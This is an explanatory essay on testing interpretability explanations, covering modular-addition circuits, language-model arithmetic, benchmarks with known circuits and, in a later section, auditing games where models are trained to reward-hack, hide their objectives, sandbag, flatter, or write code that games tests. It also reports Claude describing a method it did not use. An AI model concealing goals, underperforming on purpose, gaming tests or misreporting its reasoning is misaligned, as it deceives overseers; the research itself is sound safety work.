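Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. The nearest wrong answers score 62% as high as the right one with one frequency and 20% as high with two.

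The evidence for the last two steps is strong. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations. The results of interventions were consistent with these measurements. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than guessing.

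The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues track progress that the network's answers did not show. They measured how well the network did at each stage of training when they kept only the five frequencies in its scores. Performance on this measure began to improve thousands of passes before the ordinary test results did. The network had first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular procedure, and finally discarded the memorised answers. As Barez and colleagues recount, Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between the two procedures. From this, they correctly predicted a new effect, "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

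The second step is less certain because Nanda and colleagues attributed it to the attention heads and the neurons together, without establishing how much of the multiplication each did. This became important when other researchers found a different way to get from the circle to the answer.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the rotation procedure the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. Both begin by placing *a* and *b* on a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates, as in the identity above, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points:

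cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, and pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to determine which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

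The two procedures give each answer these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the same for every *c*, so it does not change which answer has the highest score unless it is zero. But it does change how high that score is. Here are the correct answer's scores for four sums that all equal 1 modulo 7, with *k* = 1:

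| | 4 + 4 | 0 + 1 | 3 + 5 | 2 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The Pizza algorithm is least reliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

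The researchers compared two trained networks that both answered every sum correctly. The correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between *a* and *b* in the first network, as the Pizza predicts, but hardly at all in the second. When they isolated one circle in the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as evidence that the network used the Clock.

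Whether the two procedures are extensionally equivalent depends on what counts as an output. If the network returns only its chosen answer, no test can tell them apart, except where the Pizza's scores are all zero. If it also returns its scores, an outside evaluator can distinguish them by comparing the scores for 4 + 4 with those for 2 + 6.

A second test compares gradients, which requires access to the network's internals. A gradient measures how a score would change if a number's point on the circle moved slightly in any direction. In the Pizza, only the midpoint matters, so moving *a*'s point has the same effect as moving *b*'s, and the two gradients are identical. In the Clock, the effect of moving *a*'s point depends on where *b* is. The Clock's formula gives a cosine similarity of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) between the two gradients. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this is −0.22, compared with 1 for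 the Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99 in the first network and 0.33 in the second. The second value is too low for a pure Pizza but too high for a pure Clock, which would average about 0 because cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is positive for some pairs and negative for others.

Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced trained attention with constant attention, which produced a fairly sharp transition from Clock-like to Pizza-like networks, with some apparent hybrids in between. Only about a third of their one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, and they left a detailed analysis of the rest to future work.

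### Does any network run the Clock?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the two networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded the trained networks Zhong's team had published and examined the weighted sum each neuron receives before the ReLU. If attention had already done the Clock's multiplication, the sums in a group of neurons with the same frequency would form a circle on which position depends only on *a* + *b*. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The supposed Clock network therefore also seemed to add the two points first, with the ReLU doing most of the multiplication afterward.

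This is compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues observed. They measured activations after the ReLU, where the cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) appears under either account. They also found that degree-two polynomials in sines and cosines described most neurons well, but a ReLU can produce degree-two terms from a plain sum, so that fit does not show that the attention heads did the multiplication.

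Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their data support a slightly weaker claim. Zhong's gradient test still separated networks with trained attention from networks with constant attention in many cases, though not all. Only in networks with trained attention, they also found a few neurons that received the kind of term the Clock's multiplication would produce. They describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity. Most likely, both kinds of network mainly add the points, and trained attention also does a little multiplication. That would explain why the gradient similarity was 0.33 rather than 0 or 1.

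An overlapping team, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), had already tried to unify the accounts at a more abstract level. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compared the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 4. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks approximate the method. Each neuron responds to a range of answers that are close together on its own circle, and combining neurons with different frequencies leaves only one answer. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with ideal waves, the networks usually kept their accuracy.

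This account covers more networks than either the Clock or the Pizza because it specifies fewer steps. McCracken and colleagues regarded the Clock and the Pizza as different implementations of the same abstract algorithm. Knowing that algorithm may be enough to tell which numbers a network confuses, but identifying the network's operative rule also requires knowing whether the multiplication happens in the attention heads or in the neurons. The measurements before the ReLU gave the most useful evidence on that question, because the Clock and the Pizza predict different shapes there.

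### Multiplying permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation account to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which each can be undone and any two combine to give another operation in the set. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group, and so do the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 under addition modulo *n*. The paper's main network received two of the 120 permutations of five objects and had to output their combination.

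Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. Suppose three objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each rearrangement is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works as follows:

1. It converts *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
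2. It multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. It gives each candidate *c* a score equal to the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), that is, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*.

For addition modulo *n*, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the trigonometric procedure is a special case.

The main network's scores fitted this account well. Two sets of matrices, called "standard" and "sign", explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with the ones predicted from these matrices reduced the error by 70%. The two sets also accounted for almost all of the network's encoding of its inputs.

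*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines networks trained on the same task and proposes a different procedure. Two of the six rearrangements of three objects leave the first object in place, two move it to second place, and two move it to third place. Each of these pairs is a coset. A network can use cosets to find the answer without multiplying matrices. If the first rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position 2, and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3, the combined rearrangement is in the pair that moves the first object to third place. Finding where a second object ends up then identifies the answer.

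McCracken and colleagues say this work refutes Chughtai's claim that networks generally learn the matrix procedure. But much of Chughtai's evidence could not have distinguished the two procedures. Suppose a network gives each candidate *c* one point for every object that *c* sends to the same place as *ab* does. It never multiplies matrices, yet its score always equals 1 plus the trace of the "standard" matrix. An evaluator who examined every score for every pair of permutations still could not tell whether the network had multiplied matrices or counted objects.

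In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains why both descriptions had seemed right. They call it a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, as the triangle's matrices rearrange its three corners. The operations that leave a given corner in place form a subgroup, and those that move it to a particular other corner form a coset. A neuron that uses these vectors can therefore look like a coset detector, even though its weights come from the entries of the matrices.

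Wu's team then used their explanation to prove that some of the networks were accurate. For 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% with about a third of the computation needed to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone with less computation than checking every input. These results are a better reason to prefer the team's explanation than its fit to the scores, which the matrix account also fitted well. They do not show that the explanation is complete, because the team could not prove the 95% guarantee this way for more than half of the networks.

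### Proofs as tests of an explanation

Wu's team used a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some value. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding of how the network works and may take very long. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it identifies a few properties of the weights that together guarantee the right answers.

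Gross and colleagues tried this with small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. She can check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, and separately check how reliably the network copies each of the 64 numbers. She assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If the right answer still scores highest, she has proved that the network is correct on millions of inputs without running it on each one.

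Researchers found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that explanations that matched the network better gave guaranteed minimum accuracies closer to the network's true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

A wrong explanation can make the proof longer or the guaranteed accuracy lower, but it can't make the guarantee false, because the researcher checks every property against the network's weights. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore good evidence that the network has the properties used in the proof. The proof also covers all possible inputs, whereas interchange interventions usually test only a sample.

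But such a proof does not identify a unique rule. Two explanations may lead to equally short proofs, and a proof can leave out steps the network takes if the remaining properties guarantee the answers. In the network where P's intermediate values feed into Q's, a prover could start from either set of values. A poor bound is also weak evidence against an explanation, because real weights deviate slightly from any tidy description and a worst-case proof must hold even if all these deviations push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues call the deviations "structureless errors" and consider their accumulation a key obstacle.

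Their networks had a single attention layer and no multi-layer perceptron. Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the approach to the neurons of Pizza networks. They found that these neurons together perform a kind of numerical integration, each adding a thin rectangle to the area under a curve. This explained a step that the original description of the Pizza algorithm had treated only approximately.

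### How language models add

Language models also learn to add, but they use components that serve many other tasks. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how these models add, and the sum 36 + 59 = 95 is useful for comparing those accounts.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They located the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in these models and classified what activates them. One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. For 36 + 59, neurons for "between 90 and 100" and "ends in 5" would both raise the score of 95. The researchers tested the classification with interventions and found that these neurons together accounted for most of the models'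 accuracy.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines a straight line for a number's size with circles for properties such as its last digit. On the circle with a period of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Interventions showed that the helix affects the models' answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models use a version of the Clock to combine the helices of *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, but they could not work out exactly how. The first account of modular addition had the same gap, and the later dispute is a reason for caution about the name "Clock".

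Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from more interpretable features, and traced which features influenced which. Two pathways worked in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the answer ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to select 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text without an explicit sum, such as a citation in which the model could work out a journal's year from its volume number, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised 36 + 59.

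These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to one part of the period-10 circle detects a last digit, and one that responds to part of the line detects a range. Nikankin's heuristics could thus be Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix described one neuron at a time, and Lindsey's two pathways could be the line and the circle. The three studies also examined different models, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

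The two accounts could conflict over how a model finds the last digit of a sum. It might add angles, using one operation for all digits, or look up each pair of digits in a table. Both methods give 5 for 6 and 9, but damage would affect them differently. Silencing the feature for 6 and 9 should spoil only sums with those digits if the model uses a table, whereas disrupting a general operation on angles should affect all last digits. Damage would likewise affect Evans's speakers differently depending on whether they stored whole sentences or separate words.

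Newer work shows that periodic number representations are weak evidence about which method a model uses. *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 study, reports that periodic structure appears in all kinds of language models, but that a simple linear readout can use it only under certain training and design conditions. In models trained only on addition, the way the model splits numbers into tokens determined the outcome. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1,000, and circular representations appear. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which representations emerge can depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

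A circular representation also does not guarantee that a model uses modular arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for problems involving cyclic concepts, such as finding the month six months after August. A researcher who found the months arranged on a circle might have expected addition modulo 12.

A model's errors also provide evidence about its procedure. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication mistakes, reviews earlier work in which researchers could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer followed the expected waves. That fits the trigonometric account. The paper also describes Wen and colleagues' finding that wrong answers to long additions are often off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A pure lookup table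 of digit pairs would not obviously produce this pattern.

### What Claude said about its method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had worked out 36 + 59, its answer described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They had found no sign of this procedure in the model's internal steps. According to them, the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to do addition separately, by whatever internal steps improved its predictions.

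Claude's description of carrying the 1 is a rational reconstruction in Reichenbach's sense, since its steps are valid and lead to the right answer but differ from the steps found inside the model. Behavioural tests could not have exposed this difference, because carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit both give 95. Evidence from the model's internals did expose it, but that evidence comes from an approximate copy of the model, which may leave out a step that resembles carrying.

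The school method may describe other models more accurately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and the errors Wen reports suggest that a model carries internally. The school method could therefore be a partly correct description of one model and a wrong description of another, even if both always give the correct sum.

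## Tests in which the rule is known in advance

The networks in the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza had learned to add on their own, so researchers had no known rule to check their explanations against. They could only compare how well each explanation fitted the measurements. When engineers build a system to follow a particular rule, researchers can tell if an explanation is wrong even when it fits the measurements. They can therefore use such a system to test the methods of investigation themselves.

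### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this kind of test on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording started three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulated chip and treated the games as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. They then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

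Engineers know what the analysis should have found. The chip repeatedly takes an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off, and an arithmetic unit combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Similarly, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed and 186 that only one game needed. Even those 186 are not specialised for a game. They carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed while starting up and the others did not. A researcher who removes a component from a language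 model and sees only one task suffer could wrongly conclude that the component is specialised for that task.

Other methods gave a mixture of true and misleading results:

- Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.
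- They summarised the activity of all the transistors in six components and compared these with 25 known signals. Some components followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but neither reveals that the chip executes instructions.
- They tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. This correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which is part of the arithmetic system. For Pitfall, it missed the effect in the other direction.

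Nobody could have told which of these results to trust without knowing the chip's design. The simulation already gave the state of every transistor at every moment, so more data would not have helped. It also predicted the chip's behaviour perfectly, but Jonas and Kording did not count that as understanding. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to their study, also excludes a stored simulation of a system from its definition of reverse engineering and requires a much shorter description.

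Neuroscientists disagreed about the lesson. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and change their own connections as they learn. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware, unlike a brain's. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that we do not know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. Anthony Zador, by contrast, believed that most thoughtful people in the field already shared the study's view. Jonas replied to critics that such experiments on brains are not useless, but that knowing that a broken part stops a game is very far from knowing how the part helps to compute.

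Sejnowski's objections apply only partly to artificial networks. Variability and learning are not problems, because a trained network gives the same activations each time it runs on the same input and its weights stay fixed after training. But networks have redundant pathways, which make the effects of damage harder to interpret than they were on the chip. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, therefore damaged the parts of a small game-playing network both singly and in combination. A network is also more like a brain than the chip is, because what it has learned is in its weights and not in a separate program that has to be loaded.

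A more important limit is that Jonas and Kording never tested a specific hypothesis about the chip. They say they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them, and that the damage experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip executed. Interchange interventions, by contrast, start from a proposed algorithm. The study is a warning about removing parts and looking for correlations, but it doesn't show how well a test of a good hypothesis would have done.

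### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to run such tests on transformers. Tracr is a compiler that takes programs that people can read, written in a small language called RASP, and translates them into transformer weights.

Consider a program that reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. It has two steps:

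1. Mark each letter with 1 if it is *x* and with 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, average the marks up to and including that one.

For the text *axbx*, the marks are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. To set the weights by hand, we give the residual stream one slot for each letter of the alphabet, one for the mark and one for the average. At the second position of *axbx*, for example, the slot for *x* contains 1 and the other letter slots contain 0.

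A single neuron in the first layer can carry out step 1. Its incoming weight from the slot for *x* and its outgoing weight to the slot for the mark are both 1, and its other weights are 0. An attention head in the second layer can carry out step 2. If all the weights that determine where it attends are 0, it attends equally to the current position and every earlier one. It then needs only a weight of 1 from the slot for the mark to the slot for the average. Equal attention to *n* positions multiplies each mark by 1/*n*, so the sum is the average.

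We know the rule this network uses because we built it in. But unlike in a trained network, almost all the weights are 0, every quantity has its own slot, and most of the network does nothing. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports the same features in networks that Tracr produces. A search method could do well on such a network for reasons that would not help it with a trained one. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are unrealistic and think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

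### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues used the compiled networks as teachers for more realistic ones. They built 86 transformers, 85 of them from RASP programs and one from a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The training works as follows:

1. Assign each component of the teacher to a component of a new transformer, which also has some components left over.
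2. Choose a base input and a source input. Swap a value in the teacher, swap the activation of the assigned component in the new transformer, and adjust the new transformer's weights to bring the two outputs closer.
3. Swap the activation of a leftover component, and adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for the base input.
4. Train the transformer on ordinary runs as well, so that it gives the right answers without any swaps.

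Distributed alignment search holds the network fixed and adjusts the alignment map. This procedure holds the map fixed and adjusts the network.

Step 3 was new, and Gupta and colleagues explain the need for it with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2. Suppose the network adds up the outputs of three components, 3*x*, *x* and 2 − *x*, and only the first belongs to the intended circuit. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the first component gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17. This is 3 × 5 + 2, as the circuit predicts, and the same holds for any pair of numbers. But swapping the second component gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 instead of 5, the correct answer for the base. The network passes every test of the intended circuit even though the other two components also affect the output, so step 3 penalises effects from components outside the circuit.

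Training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on a separate set of inputs. The finished networks had weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and a circuit search also gave more similar results for the two kinds of network.

The known answer is slightly less certain than in a compiled network because it depends on the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping in values from other inputs, some of them affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, although researchers generally consider zeroing unreliable. The training also determines what each component contributes to the answer but not how it computes that contribution, so two networks with the same official circuit could differ inside a component.

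Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A method called ACDC, which intervenes on connections to decide which to keep, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several steps did not differ significantly from ACDC.

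This ranking may partly reflect how the test networks were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks to perfection. Small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

### Correct circuits and faithful circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes one network with a known circuit for indirect object identification and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and multiple-choice science questions from school.

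For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues can only measure whether a circuit behaves like the whole model. Let *m* be the difference between the scores of two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit that recovers nothing has *f* = 0, and one that matches the whole network has *f* = 1. They calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes and use the results to estimate its average distance from 1 over all sizes. A distance of 0 is best.

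The table compares some of the methods on indirect object identification. Only the first column of numbers measures whether a method found the right connections.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact effect of swapping each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
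| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues rate averaging over inputs as the best method overall because its circuits were the most faithful on average across models and tasks. On the known circuit, however, it did no better than information flow routes, a method whose circuits in Qwen 2.5 were barely more faithful than random ones. Measuring each connection's effect exactly produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but it ranked the known circuit's connections worse than guessing would. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method's results were uneven because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it considers each connection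 separately, although removing several at once can have a different effect.

A method can therefore be good at finding circuits that behave like the model but poor at finding the right connections, or the reverse. It is unclear how often this happens, because the comparison involves different networks and only one of them has a known circuit.

In another part of the benchmark, participants receive a proposed algorithm for a task and must locate one of its variables in a model's activations. The benchmark scores each proposed location using interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm determines the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. On the easier science questions, distributed alignment search reached an interchange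 intervention accuracy (IIA) of 84% for the position and 99% for the letter in the best layer of Llama 3.1.

For two-digit addition, the proposed algorithm carries the 1. The method scored only 65% in the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35% in the best layer of Gemma 2. Wrong sums can't explain these low scores, because Mueller and colleagues excluded inputs that the model got wrong. But the scores don't necessarily count against the method, because we don't know that these models carry the 1. The models may add in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently does.

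### Auditing models with a planted habit

Nobody has compiled a large language model from a program, but developers can train one to have a particular objective or habit and ask others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high ratings in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of auditors looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. In another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed but could not identify them from inputs and outputs alone.

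People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictitious model called PRISM-4 that has one of 14 habits. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

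Sheshadri and colleagues planted each habit in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Many of the resulting models revealed the habit when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. One form of this training only showed the models good evasive answers, while a stronger form also penalised answers that revealed the habit. The 14 habits, two ways of planting them and two forms of further training produced 56 models.

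The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the habit. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates over all the models:

| Tools | Needs access to internals? | Success |
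|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and generated beginnings of texts for the model to complete | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated openings for the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and generated prompts for the model to write the user's turn | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Chat and activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

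With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Its highest success rate, 58%, came with text completion, in which another language model wrote the beginnings of many texts and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the beginnings itself, its success rate was no higher than with chat alone, largely because it never used the tool in two thirds of those audits.

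Individual models differed widely from the averages. For models that had learned their habit from documents, text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger training against confession. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to produce similar documents when it continues a text. The agent would then learn the habit from the training material, without learning how the model chooses its answers. For models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

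Tools that use a model's internals helped in some cases. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 audits by chat, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe activations in words. Text completion did slightly better, with 15. After the stronger training against confession, the agent was less successful on average with the internal tools than with chat alone.

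These figures measure how well an agent uses a tool, so a low figure does not mean the model's internals lacked the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. Pushing activations towards honesty often made the models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

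### From planted rules to learned ones

Gupta and colleagues describe their networks as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on small networks that perform one task will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This argument is reasonable when the method itself causes the failure, but weaker when the cause is an oddity of the test networks, such as their tiny gradients. A method's success on these networks is even harder to extrapolate, because a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

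Planted habits may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that training on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A habit that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be more diffuse. But a model that picked up a bad habit by accident may not have been trained to conceal it, so it could be easier to audit than the hardest of the 56 models. Nobody knows which kind of planted model is the best guide to future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

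The agent also knew that every model in the benchmark had a planted habit, and wrong guesses were not penalized as long as one of the ten was right. The success rates therefore do not measure how often the same agent would report a hidden habit in a model that had none. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to worry about such false reports, especially when using a tool that produces false confessions, because there would be no known answer to check them against.

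An auditor who correctly guesses a model's habit has not identified the procedure that produces it. Suppose the auditor reports that a model favours Russia's interests. The model may estimate how each possible answer would affect Russia and choose accordingly, or it may have learned separate responses to NATO, gas pipelines and sanctions. The guess would be correct in both cases, though the two models would probably behave differently when a user raises a new dispute. Tracr's networks have a fully known procedure, but they are tiny. Researchers know the habits of the large audited models but not their procedures, except in models they have trained on known decision weights.

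## What models say about their own rules

Researchers could check Claude's claim that it carried the 1 because they had traced the same sum inside the model. Usually they have only the model's own account. Asking a model how it reached an answer takes almost no effort, but the reply is evidence about the rule it actually used only if certain conditions hold.

### Asking the natives

Quine considered testing which of two equivalent grammars speakers use by asking them. A linguist could ask an English speaker whether the real parts of the sentence ABC are AB and C or A and BC. Quine called this an "oddly warped circle". He argued that the linguist does not understand the question herself, because she is still looking for a test of what makes one division real.

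Agreement among speakers does not show that their reports are accurate. Quine gave the example of an experiment by the psychologist Smith Stevens, who asked people when one sound was twice as loud as another. Their answers followed a regular curve when he plotted them against physical volume, but Quine could not tell what the regularity meant. People might hear loudness alike and use the words alike. They might all make the same error in estimating physical volume, or differences in how they use the words might offset differences in what they hear. Similarly, a model that describes carrying the 1 every time someone asks how it adds may be consistent only because textbooks consistently describe addition that way.

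An independent test avoids this circularity. Suppose the P network could output sentences, and one of them stated that its second middle unit blocks the output when both inputs are 1. We know what would make this true, and we could check it by silencing the unit.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson checked the reasons people gave for their choices against independent evidence. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

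Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices as an onlooker would, using a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. The theory may be right, so a correct explanation does not prove that the person observed their own decision process. Language models have learned from an enormous number of human explanations and can therefore produce plausible reasons for almost anything.

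### Reporting known weights

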